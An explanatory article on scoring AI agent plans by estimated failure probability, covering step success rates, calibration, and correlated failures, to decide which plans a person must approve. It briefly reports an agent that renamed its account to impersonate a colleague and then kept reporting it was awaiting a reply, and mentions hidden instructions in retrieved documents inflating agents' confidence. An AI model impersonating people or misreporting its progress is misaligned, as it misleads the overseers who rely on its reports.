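# Estimating whether a multi-step agent plan will succeed, and deciding which plans need human approval

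## The product formula and the approval step it feeds

Plan-level risk scoring is a method for deciding which of an AI agent's plans a person should check before the agent carries them out. The score estimates the probability that a plan will fail. In the simplest version, software multiplies the success rates of the plan's steps, subtracts the product from one, and compares the result with a limit the operator has chosen. A plan under the limit runs immediately, and one over it waits for a person's approval.

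An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to pursue a goal through several actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that break a goal into a plan, call outside tools, retrieve documents, keep a memory and act step by step in an environment. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a customer database, a payment system or an email account. A chatbot's user can correct it after every reply, but agents often work without that correction. This matters because each subtask's output feeds the next, so an early error carries through to the end, as Benson explains in *How to reason about agent performance*. If an agent opens the hotel page when it should book a flight, entering the right dates won't get the flight booked.

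A plan is the list of actions an agent proposes, a step is one of those actions, and a run is one execution of the plan. Holding a plan for approval means stopping the agent after it proposes the plan and before it takes the first step, so that a reviewer can read the plan and approve, change or refuse it. A plan is held if its score is above the approval threshold.

Scoring the plan as a whole can reveal risk that a reviewer would miss by looking at the steps one at a time. A step with a success rate of 0.95 would not seem alarming, but a plan with six such steps in a row can fail in more than a quarter of its runs.

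### The formula and its two assumptions

For a plan of n steps the formula is:

plan failure probability = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the success probability of step 1, p₂ that of step 2, and so on. Each p is a marginal step probability, the share of all runs in which that step succeeds, whatever happened before it. The product in brackets, the product estimate, is used in place of the plan success probability, the chance that the whole plan reaches its goal.

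The formula needs two assumptions. The all-steps-must-succeed assumption is that the plan succeeds exactly when every step does, so no later step can repair an earlier failure. The independence assumption is that one step's success doesn't change the chances of the others, which allows their separate success rates to be multiplied. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the same two conditions for the formula in its engineering handbook, where the steps are hardware components and the first failure brings down the system.

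Agents often violate both assumptions. Steps that rely on the same record, or on the same reading of the request, tend to fail together. Agents also retry, which breaks the assumption that nothing can be repaired later. Lin and colleagues call this assumption the "absorbing-failure convention" and point out that it doesn't hold for an agent that repeats a failed tool call or makes a new plan after a wrong step.

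### A six-step invoice correction

Suppose a company has overcharged a customer and asks an agent to put it right. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Find the customer's record.
2. Read the contract.
3. Compute the refund.
4. Issue the refund.
5. Update the ledger.
6. Email the customer.

Each of the six steps succeeds in 0.95 of runs. All six execute even after an error, so an agent that has opened the wrong record still reads a contract, computes an amount and pays it out. Every step therefore has an outcome in every run, which makes the 0.95 figures easy to interpret. If the agent stopped at the first error, later steps would have no outcome in some runs, and step 6's success rate over all runs would count emails the agent never wrote as failures, along with bad emails.

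The product of the six rates is 0.95⁶, or 0.735, so the probability that the plan fails is 0.265. The plan would need human approval at a threshold of 0.20 but would run without it at 0.30.

A quicker calculation gives nearly the same answer. Each step fails in 0.05 of runs, and six times 0.05 is 0.30. To see why the two figures are close, picture 1,000 runs. They contain 6,000 steps, of which about 300 fail. If the failures are independent, about 232 runs contain exactly one failed step and about 33 contain two or more, which makes 265 failed runs. Adding up the step failure rates counts those 33 runs more than once. In algebra, with q for the failure rate of a step:

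1 − (1 − q)⁶ = 6q − 15q² + 20q³ − …

The term 6q is the simple sum of the six steps' failure probabilities, 0.30. The term 15q² subtracts 0.0375 to correct for the fifteen pairs of steps that can fail in the same run. The next term adds 0.0025, and the remaining terms are too small to matter.

The sum is therefore a good approximation when it is small, though it overestimates the probability of failure. It is a poor approximation for long or unreliable plans, where it can reach or exceed 1. The table gives the failure probability for plans of three lengths, with the sum of the step failure rates in brackets.

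| Number of steps | Each step succeeds in 0.90 of runs | Each step succeeds in 0.95 of runs | Each step succeeds in 0.99 of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 (0.50) | 0.226 (0.25) | 0.049 (0.05) |
| 10 | 0.651 (1.00) | 0.401 (0.50) | 0.096 (0.10) |
| 20 | 0.878 (2.00) | 0.642 (1.00) | 0.182 (0.20) |

Halving the failure rate of the steps buys roughly twice the length: ten steps at 0.95 fail about as often as five steps at 0.90. Benson turns the formula round to ask how good the steps must be. If a plan of n steps is to succeed with probability R, the average step needs a success rate of at least R to the power 1/n. For the invoice plan to succeed in 0.95 of runs, each step would have to succeed in about 0.9915 of them. For a hundred-step task and a target of 0.90, the requirement is about 0.9989. (Benson prints 99.98 per cent for this case, apparently a slip for 99.89.)

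These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every step must succeed. Suppose the agent noticed every failed step and could retry it once, with the same 0.95 chance of success, independent of the first attempt. A step would then fail only if both attempts failed, which has a probability of 0.0025, and the failure probability of the six-step plan would drop from 0.265 to about 0.015. Engineers get a similar gain from redundant parts, which let a system survive the loss of a component. However, not every step can be retried safely. An agent that opens the wrong record can close it and open the right one without harm, but it may be unable to take back a refund that has reached the wrong person's account.

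### Failure probability and uncertainty

The score is often loosely called "plan-level uncertainty", but it is the probability that the plan will fail. Uncertainty about whether a plan will succeed is greatest when success and failure are equally likely, whereas the score keeps rising as failure becomes more likely. A plan with a 0.02 chance of success therefore scores 0.98, even though its outcome is almost certain.

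Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, differs from failure probability. For an outcome with success probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. A plan that is as likely to fail as to succeed has the maximum entropy, 1 bit. The invoice plan has 0.83 bits. A plan with a 0.02 chance of success has 0.14 bits, and so does a plan with a 0.98 chance. An approval rule based on entropy would therefore hold the plan with even odds for review but let both of the others run, including the one that will almost certainly fail. Failure probability is better for deciding which plans should wait, provided people remember that it measures how likely a plan is to fail, not how uncertain the outcome is. A reviewer who receives a plan with a failure probability of 0.98 has little to decide, because the plan needs replacing.

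The score leaves out uncertainty about the step probabilities themselves. An operator might estimate 0.95 for a step after 19 successes in 20 runs, or after 19,000 in 20,000, and the formula gives 0.265 for the invoice plan either way. Lin and colleagues make the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task, and epistemic uncertainty, which is missing knowledge that more data could in principle supply. A reviewer cannot tell from the score alone which kind is present, although they need different remedies. If the customer's request has two sensible readings, the agent should ask which one is right, but if the agent lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or hand the matter over.

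### From missile parts to plans

Engineers were multiplying success rates long before anyone applied the idea to software agents. The formula comes from the German V-1 missile programme of the Second World War, though accounts differ on who derived it. According to Høyland and Rausand, in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten missiles all failed, on the launching pad or by falling into the English Channel, even though their parts had been carefully made. The mathematician Robert Lusser, brought in as a consultant, derived the product law: where every component must work, the reliability of the system is the product of the reliabilities of its components. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) credits the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka, who considered a set of identical parts, but says the formula is sometimes called "Lusser's law". It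 is more commonly called the formula for a series system, by analogy with a circuit that stops working when any one component breaks. The formula explained why missiles made from good parts could still be unreliable, since a hundred parts that each work 99 times in 100 make a system that works about 37 times in 100.

The threshold came from AI planning, the field that writes programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Classical planners assumed that actions always have their intended effects. In the 1990s several groups dropped that assumption and looked for plans that were likely enough to work. Robert Goldman and Mark Boddy (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, let the user choose a number ε and had the program search for a plan whose success probability was at least 1 − ε. Draper, Hanks and Weld (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information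 Gathering*, likewise made a minimum success probability part of the problem that their planner, C-BURIDAN, had to solve. (Both papers date from 1994 and went online in 2013.)

A planner can set a threshold on plan success without using the product formula, as C-BURIDAN did. Goldman and Boddy's construction is closer to the formula because it assumes that the outcomes of conditional actions are independent. Draper and colleagues, who developed C-BURIDAN, instead define plan success through the state of the world, meaning a complete list of the facts that matter to the task. Each action turns one state into others with given probabilities. The simplest way to assess a plan is to follow these changes through the whole sequence and add up the probabilities of all final states in which the goal holds.

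In their example, a robot must paint a widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then notify a supervisor. The widget has a 0.3 chance of being flawed, painting works with probability 0.95, and the plan's probability of success must reach a threshold of 0.8. A plan that only paints and ships succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, which is below the threshold. The planner therefore adds an inspection that detects the blemish on a flawed widget with probability 0.9, and the robot ships or rejects the widget depending on the result. The new plan succeeds with probability (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) × 0.95 = 0.9215, so the planner accepts it.

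The calculation does multiply probabilities, because Draper and colleagues assume that the chance outcomes of actions are independent once the modelled state is known. If paint adheres poorly in humid weather, the designer must either include humidity in the state or fold its effect into the 0.05 failure rate. Unlike the product formula, though, the method lets a step's chance of success depend on what earlier steps did. Painting removes the blemish but not the flaw, so a robot that paints before inspecting learns nothing about the flaw. With the numbers above, painting first lowers the success probability from 0.9215 back to 0.665. Multiplying one fixed success rate per action would give the same answer in either order.

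Eight years later Younes and Musliner, in *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling*, applied the threshold to the probability of failure. In one example, an unmanned aircraft must begin an evasive manoeuvre before a radar threat leads to a hit, so success depends on timing as well as the plan's actions. Their program simulates runs of the plan one after another, counts the failures, and stops once the count is enough to accept or reject the plan at error rates chosen beforehand. The aircraft plan passes with a failure threshold of 0.05 and a limit of 200 time units. This result depends on the time limit, because the same plan cannot fail within the first 120 units and is almost certain to fail if it runs for ever.

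When a plan missed the threshold, these programs revised it or kept searching without a reviewer, whereas an approval system for agents passes the plan to a person. The planners also had a written model of the possible states and of how each action changes them, which few operators of a language-model agent have. Draper and colleagues concede that even with such a model, C-BURIDAN could solve only very small problems. An accounts department that wants a score for its invoice agent is more likely to have a log of past runs, from which it can at least count how often each step went right.

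## Estimating the success probability of each step

### What counts as a successful step

An accounts department has to define success before it can count how often a step succeeded. Lin and colleagues compare two conventions. A local label marks a step as successful if it achieves its own purpose, while a survival label does so if the plan can still reach its goal afterwards.

The two labels can disagree in either direction. If the agent opens the wrong customer's record, step 1 fails its local label but passes its survival label, because the mistake can still be undone. In step 4, the agent might pay the correct refund in a way that closes the invoice and makes the ledger update impossible. That step passes its local label but fails its survival label, because the plan can no longer succeed.

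Local labels are easier to collect because a reviewer can compare the record with the customer's name, or the refund with the contract, without knowing how the run ended. But the reviewer needs a rule for steps that work correctly on wrong input, such as a refund computed accurately from another customer's contract. In the invoice example, such a step counts as a failure, because the 0.95 rates are for getting the right result for the customer who was overcharged. Counting it as a success would give the later steps higher rates, so figures collected under the two rules shouldn't be mixed.

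With survival labels, the plan succeeds exactly when every step passes, even if the agent retries or repairs its mistakes, so the all-steps-must-succeed assumption holds by definition. But nobody can see during a run whether a successful continuation exists. An engineer can estimate the chances by restarting the agent many times from the state the step left behind. If 14 of 20 continuations reach the goal, the plan has roughly a 0.70 chance from that point. One success proves that the plan could still succeed, which may be true even if all 20 continuations fail. The restarts need a copy of the environment, because a second real refund would start from a different state than the first. As Lin and colleagues point out, estimating survival amounts to estimating the plan's success, which the step probabilities were supposed to provide.

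Survival labels count every step after the plan is lost as a failure, so a step's success rate should be calculated only from the runs that were still alive before it. Suppose each step loses 5 per cent of the plans that are still alive. Of 1,000 runs, 950 survive step 1 and about 902 survive step 2. The success rate for step 2 is 902 divided by 950, or about 0.95. Dividing by all 1,000 runs would give 0.90, and multiplying rates calculated that way would count the losses from step 1 again at every later step.

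Most logs record how a run ended but not which steps succeeded. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) plans to use the final outcome as a weak substitute for step labels, comparing the average or lowest step confidence in a run with whether the run succeeded. This may be good enough for testing a confidence score, but it can't be used to estimate each step's success rate. If the department gave every step the label of its run, each step of the invoice plan would appear to succeed in 0.735 of runs instead of 0.95, and the product of the six rates would be only 0.16. Someone has to label individual steps, at least for a sample of runs.

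### Counting successes in the log

Once labels exist, the simplest estimate for each type of step is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If the agent attempts every step even after an error, as in the invoice example, this ratio gives the marginal step probability. If the agent stops at the first failed step, it attempts later steps only when all earlier ones have succeeded, so the ratio gives the conditional step probability.

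Grouping steps into types is a matter of judgement. An agent might search the web through three different tools, and treating each tool as its own type would leave few examples of each. Mao proposes grouping actions automatically. A program first clusters them by tool name, arguments and documentation, and a language model then refines the clusters and names them, with a target of six to ten types. Three researchers would independently sort 200 actions per benchmark into these types, and Mao would accept the grouping only if they agreed well enough.

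The success rate for a broad type of step averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose 80 per cent of refund calculations involve a simple contract and succeed at a rate of 0.98, while the rest involve several amendments and succeed at 0.83. The logged rate is 0.95, which is too low for the simple contracts and much too high for the amended ones. Splitting the type would help, but it leaves fewer trials for estimating each rate. Logs also go out of date when the operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

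People tend to underestimate how much the number of trials matters. With 19 successes in 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a step's true success rate is about 0.75 to 0.999. The invoice plan's probability of failure would be 0.82 if all six steps had the lower rate, and 0.01 if they all had the upper rate. With 19,000 successes in 20,000 runs, the plan's probability of failure would be between about 0.25 and 0.28.

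A log with no failures at all is easy to misread. It doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, only that high failure rates are implausible. If a step fails with probability q, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the log at 95 per cent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a step succeeds in all 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is just under 0.01. A step that fails once in 200 attempts on average would still pass all 300 trials about 22 per cent of the time. If a plan has six steps and each has passed 300 trials without a failure, every step could still have a failure rate near 0.01, and the plan would then fail in almost 6 per cent of runs.

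The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a demanding target. The invoice plan needs a step success rate of 0.9915 to succeed in 0.95 of runs, and demonstrating that rate takes 351 trials per step without a failure. A hundred-step task with a target of 0.90 takes more than 2,800 per step. To show a failure rate below 0.01, an operator needs 299 trials if none fail, but 473 if one does. These figures assume that trials are independent and resemble future work, so processing the same easy invoice 300 times doesn't count as 300 trials.

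### Asking the model for its confidence

A language model can estimate the probability of success for each step separately, whereas a logged success rate is the same for every step of a type. The operator instructs the model to include with each proposed action the probability that it is right. This needs no labelled data and adds about one line of output per step.

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of prompting a model for its confidence. In one test, a kitchen robot had to move objects between a counter, drawers and bins. With the simplest prompt, the model received the scene and the instruction and replied with an action and a confidence between 0 and 100. Other prompts had it analyse the task before answering, list several candidate actions with a probability for each, or rate its own answer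 in a separate exchange. The step-level prompt had it break the problem into steps, give a confidence for each, and finish with an answer and an overall confidence. These were steps in the model's reasoning rather than actions by the robot, so an operator who wants a confidence for a plan step such as "issue the refund" should list the plan's steps in the prompt.

Asking for confidence step by step helped little. Yin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between confidence and success, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. In the kitchen, the step-level prompt scored 0.247 and the simplest prompt 0.221. When a robot arm had to rearrange blocks and bowls on a table, the step-level prompt scored 0.161 and the simplest 0.328. The researchers got better results in both settings, 0.454 and 0.635, by combining a small neural network trained on labelled tasks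 with a measure of how unfamiliar the task was. Even this combined score is not a probability, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it still has to be calibrated against actual success rates.

Rank correlation doesn't measure overconfidence, since subtracting 20 points from every confidence score would leave the correlation unchanged. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all three prompting methods it tested produced confidence well above the observed success rate, though the scores were still useful for ranking actions. According to the paper, the agents were overconfident because an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen instead of criticising it.

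A fixed deduction cannot correct the problem because the size of the error varies with the task and the tool. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and other tools that retrieve evidence from noisy sources make agents systematically overconfident.

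Stated confidence can be too low as well as too high. When Lin and colleagues ran two open-weight models on simulated household tasks, the models' stated confidence in each step was too low on average at all 50 step positions. The labelling rule probably contributed, because a step counted as correct whenever it didn't move the agent further from the goal, and most steps met that standard. Yet when the agents made their first error, their average stated confidence in that action was about 0.85.

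Hidden instructions in a retrieved document can also make stated confidence misleading, because they can both lead the agent to the wrong action and raise the confidence it reports.

### Comparing repeated samples

Another approach is to generate the same step several times and see how often the answers agree. If eight of ten attempts at the refund calculation give €120 and two give €102, the estimate for €120 is 0.8. This requires no labels or access to the model's internals, but the sampling must allow some randomness.

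For answers in ordinary language, the program should compare meanings, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. One method, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. According to Lin and colleagues, this usually takes about ten generations per answer, plus a number of comparisons that can grow with the square of the sample size. Ten samples for each of the six invoice steps would take 60 generations before the plan started.

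Actions are harder to compare than answers. Two differently written database queries may return the same rows, and two identical requests may return different results if the database changes between them. The operator has to define which differences matter. For example, two refunds might count as different if the recipient or amount differs, but not if only the wording of the reference line does. The agent must also propose the sampled actions without executing them, because otherwise sampling a refund ten times would issue ten refunds.

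Agreement among samples shows that the model is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. If all ten calculations start from the wrong contract, they may all give the same wrong amount. More samples can't correct an error that every sample shares, so a vote share of 1.0 should not go into the product of the step probabilities as a success probability of 1.0.

### Checking the step

The remaining source of information is a check outside the original answer. A test can confirm that the refund is no larger than the invoice. A dry run can test the plan in a copy of the accounting system, and a second model can review each proposed step. Unlike repeated samples, these checks can use information that the agent didn't.

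To convert a check's result into a success probability, the operator needs to know how often the check catches bad steps and how often it rejects good ones. Suppose a reviewing model flags 80 per cent of bad steps and 5 per cent of good ones. Of 10,000 steps with a success rate of 0.95, it passes 9,025 good steps and 100 bad ones, so a step that passes has a success probability of 0.989. It flags 475 good steps and 400 bad ones, so a flagged step still has a success probability of 0.54. If all six invoice steps passed, the product estimate of the plan's failure probability would drop from 0.265 to 0.064.

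The 80 per cent catch rate is the weak point in this calculation, because only bad steps provide evidence about it and they are scarce. A thousand labelled steps would contain about 50 bad ones, which is only enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points either way.

An average catch rate may also be misleading for particular kinds of error. The test that compares the refund with the invoice total would accept a plausible amount taken from the wrong contract. A dry run would miss a refund that the practice system accepts but the real payment provider rejects. A second model built on the same base model, or given the same wrong record, may repeat the first model's mistake. Lin and colleagues make this point about multi-agent systems, where agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the agents share training or sources. An operator should therefore test a check on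 the kinds of error it is meant to catch.

### Calibration and how to correct it

Stated confidence, vote shares and check results all need to be compared with actual outcomes. A score is calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the steps given that probability succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an analyst groups the steps into bins by stated probability, finds the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of steps.

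Suppose that 700 of 1,000 refund calculations have a stated confidence of 0.97 and a success rate of 0.93, while the other 300 have a stated confidence of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.68. The expected calibration error is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 0.064. The result depends partly on how the analyst chooses the bins, so comparisons between scores should use the same bins.

A calibrated score can be useless for telling cases apart. In the example, 85.5% of calculations succeed, so giving every case a probability of 0.855 would reduce the calibration error to zero but hide the difference between easy and hard refunds. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, penalises this loss. Lower is better, and the score is 0.116 for the original confidence and 0.124 for the constant. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active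 Signal*, describe a similar conflict in reasoning tasks, where methods with good overall calibration often do poorly at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

The program can correct each stated confidence by replacing it with the success rate observed at that value in labelled cases. In the example, it would replace 0.97 with 0.93 and 0.80 with 0.68, which lowers the Brier score to 0.111. When there are many different values, isotonic regression sorts the cases by stated confidence and merges neighbouring groups until the observed success rate never falls as confidence rises. Platt scaling instead fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. It needs less data, but it fits badly if the errors don't follow such a curve. The cases used to fit any correction must be separate from those used to test it.

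Lin and colleagues examined how many labelled runs such a correction needs. Their agent answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, and at each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The correction works the same way for these whole-run forecasts as for forecasts about a single step. With 25 labelled runs, it reduced the calibration error in about three quarters of the trials, and with 200 it almost always did. It did not improve the ranking of good and bad runs, because it keeps the scores in the same order apart from creating ties.

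The same experiment shows that an overall correction can conceal a local error. Recalibration reduced the calibration error over all steps from 0.125 to 0.028, but at step 6 it increased the forecast's overestimate from 0.320 to 0.414. Only 15 runs reached that step, so they had little influence on the fitted curve. An operator with enough data should fit separate corrections for different step types, or at least check the error for each type and position. The operator should also collect new labelled cases for each new model or tool.

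### How small errors multiply

A small calibration error in each step can produce a large one for the plan. If an agent states a success probability of 0.97 for each of ten steps, the product is 0.74, but if the true rate is 0.93, the product is 0.48. The plan then seems to fail about a quarter of the time when it actually fails about half the time. The same error can change the approval decision for a plan with only six steps. The plan's failure probability is 0.17 at the stated rate and 0.35 at the true one, so with an approval threshold of 0.20, the plan would run without the human approval it needs.

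The relative error of the product is approximately the sum of the relative errors of the steps, so errors do the most harm when they point in the same direction, as they do when an agent is systematically overconfident. If the true rate is 0.93 and the agent states 0.95 for half of the ten steps and 0.91 for the other half, the errors nearly cancel and the product is still 0.48.

Lin and colleagues tested this effect on chains of four questions drawn from GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, answered each chain either in one shared context, with the earlier items still in view, or in separate contexts. This made four conditions with 150 chains each. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. Because every question had a known answer, the researchers had an exact label for each step, which real agent logs rarely contain.

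The model's average stated confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, but its accuracy was only 0.73 to 0.79. The researchers multiplied these confidences along each chain, and the table shows the results. The last column gives the result for a logistic regression, a simple statistical model they fitted to predict chain success from summaries of the same four confidences, such as their mean and minimum.

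| Condition | Share of answers right | Calibration error per answer | Share of chains right | Calibration error of the product | Calibration error of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared context | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Mathematics, separate contexts | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| Trivia, shared context | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.132 |
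| Trivia, separate contexts | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.175 |

Calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps grew to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. The fitted model removed most of this error without accounting for how one answer affects another, which suggests that the main problem here was the poor step confidences, not multiplying them. Multiplying the actual success rates gave good predictions when the answers were independent. For mathematics in separate contexts, the predicted chain success rate was 0.392 and the actual rate was 0.380.

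Only the mathematics chains in a shared context showed measurable dependence between errors, so the effects of overconfidence and dependence can be separated there. The product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the actual success rates was 0.372, and the share of successful chains was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore added 0.840 − 0.372 = 0.468 to the overestimate. Dependence reduced it by 0.420 − 0.372 = 0.048, because more chains are error-free when errors cluster in the same chains. The net overestimate was 0.468 − 0.048 = 0.420.

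For this model and these questions, correcting the step confidences mattered about ten times as much as allowing for dependence. This ratio should not be applied to working agents. The evidence for dependence was weak, with a correlation of 0.089 (confidence interval 0.023 to 0.159) in one of four conditions. More importantly, no question in a chain needed the answer to an earlier one, so errors had little opportunity to spread. Lin and colleagues found stronger dependence in their household tasks. In the invoice plan, every step after the first relies on the record that the first step opened.

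## What changes when steps share state

### How steps come to fail together

If the agent opens the wrong customer's record in step 1, all six steps of the invoice plan fail. The record is shared state, meaning something that several steps rely on, and opening the wrong one is a shared cause of failure. Misreading the request has the same effect. If the customer complained about the March invoice and the agent looks up May's, all its later work will be on the wrong invoice, however careful it is.

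*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the rest of the run reporting that it was waiting for a reply. All 81 of those remaining turns relied on the false belief that Alex had received the question.

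One study traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault. In 71 of them, the fault was in the goals, plans, notes and other working knowledge that later steps reuse. The median fault appeared 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agents saw information that contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation. The sample contains only failures, so the study can't show how often agents make such mistakes and recover.

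Steps can also depend on each other through the context window, the text a model can see when it chooses its next action. A wrong figure that enters the context early can reappear in later steps. Shared tools and credentials also link steps. If the password for the accounting system has expired, the agent can neither issue the refund nor update the ledger.

Two steps can fail together even when neither affects the other. A model that confuses day and month may misread a date in the contract and later enter a different date wrongly in the ledger. Steps also tend to fail together when some customers' cases are harder than others. A contract with many amendments is likely to cause trouble at several steps, while a simple one may cause none.

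### How far dependence can move the answer

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

probability that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the product of the two success probabilities. For two steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, the formula gives 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ. If ρ is 1, the steps always fail in the same runs, and the probability that both succeed is 0.95. If they never fail in the same run, that probability drops to 0.90. The correlation is then only −0.053, because even independent steps with such low failure rates would rarely fail together.

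The same reasoning gives limits for a plan of any length, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ plan success probability ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The invoice plan's success probability is highest, at 0.95, if all six steps fail in the same 5 per cent of runs. It is lowest, at 0.70, if each step fails in a different 5 per cent, because 30 per cent of runs then fail. If the step probabilities are right and every step must succeed, dependence between steps can put the true probability at most 0.035 below the product estimate of 0.735, but as much as 0.215 above it.

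An operator who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other can therefore use the lower bound, one minus the sum of the failure rates, as a worst case. For the invoice plan, this is only slightly below the product. For long plans, the range is too wide to be much use. With twenty steps at 0.95, the product is 0.358, but the true probability of success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

Multiplying step confidences can give the wrong probability for a plan even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. But the plan succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

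Measuring the correlation between every pair of steps is also not enough. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed half the time, independently, and step 3 succeeds exactly when steps 1 and 2 both succeed or both fail. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, but all three succeed in a quarter of runs, not the eighth you get by multiplying their success rates.

### A shared cause in the invoice plan

Suppose that in 4 per cent of runs the agent opens the wrong record, perhaps because two customers have the same name, and all six steps fail. In the other 96 per cent, the steps fail independently. For each step still to succeed in 0.95 of all runs, its failure rate in the runs with the right record must be 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104. The success probability of the plan is then:

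0.96 × (1 − 0.0104)⁶ ≈ 0.902

The product estimate is still 0.735, because the six marginal step probabilities haven't changed. The table compares what happens in 1,000 runs.

| | Independent failures | Wrong record in 4 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed steps | 300 | 300 |
| Failed runs | 265 | 98 |
| Failed steps per failed run | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Plan failure probability | 0.265 | 0.098 |

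Both columns contain 300 failed steps. With the shared cause, 240 of them are in the 40 runs that used the wrong record, and the other 60 are spread over about 58 other runs. Fewer runs therefore fail, but those that do have more failed steps on average.

With an approval threshold of 0.20, an operator using the product estimate would send all of these plans to a reviewer, although fewer than one in ten would fail. The operator could not detect this mistake from the step success rates alone, because they are 0.95 in both columns. They would have to check which steps failed in the same run.

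### The exact product

Multiplication gives the right answer under any kind of dependence if the probabilities are conditional. Let sₖ be the conditional step probability, the chance that step k succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The chain rule of probability then gives:

plan success probability = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

In the invoice example, s₁ is 0.95. Once step 1 has succeeded, the agent must have the right record, so each later step has a conditional success probability of about 0.9896. The product is 0.95 × 0.9896⁵, or 0.902, which matches the direct calculation.

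To estimate s₄ from a log, an analyst takes only the runs in which steps 1 to 3 succeeded and calculates the fraction in which step 4 also succeeded. Fewer runs qualify for later steps. If every conditional probability is 0.90, only about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without an error. Other methods model the dependence between steps directly. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), for instance, separates the uncertainty in a decision from the uncertainty carried over from earlier ones.

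Lin and colleagues derive the exact error that comes from using marginal probabilities instead. Let R be the true success probability of the plan:

R − p₁p₂…pₙ = the sum, for k from 2 to n, of (s₁…sₖ₋₁) × (sₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁…pₙ)

Each term is the effect of correcting one step. The first factor is the chance of reaching that step without an error, the middle factor is the difference between the step's conditional and marginal probabilities, and the last is the product of the marginal probabilities of the later steps. Because the outer factors are at most 1, the total error cannot exceed the sum of the absolute differences |sₖ − pₖ|.

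For the invoice plan, the difference is about 0.0396 at each step from 2 to 6. The five terms, each between 0.031 and 0.036, add up to 0.166, the gap between 0.902 and 0.735. The error can be at most 5 × 0.0396, or 0.198.

A second formula links these differences to correlation:

sₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed. The coefficient ρₖ, which Lin and colleagues call prefix coupling, is the correlation between step k succeeding and all earlier steps succeeding. If ρₖ is positive at every step, the product of the marginal probabilities underestimates the plan's probability of success.

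The last square root grows as fewer runs stay free of errors, which is why weak coupling can matter in a long plan. It is 0.23 when 95 per cent of runs are still free of errors, 1 when half are, and 2 when only a fifth are. The same growth makes the upper limit on the error useless for many long plans, because the limit rises above 1 and no error in a probability can be larger than that. In a 20-step example with a conditional success rate of 0.90 per step, Lin and colleagues find that the limit exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

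### When the true figure is worse than the product

Whether the product of step probabilities overestimates a plan's chance of success depends on which probabilities are multiplied. People often claim that it must, because errors snowball. The probabilities might be marginal, conditional, or success rates from isolated tests, in which a tester gives each step correct input and a fresh context.

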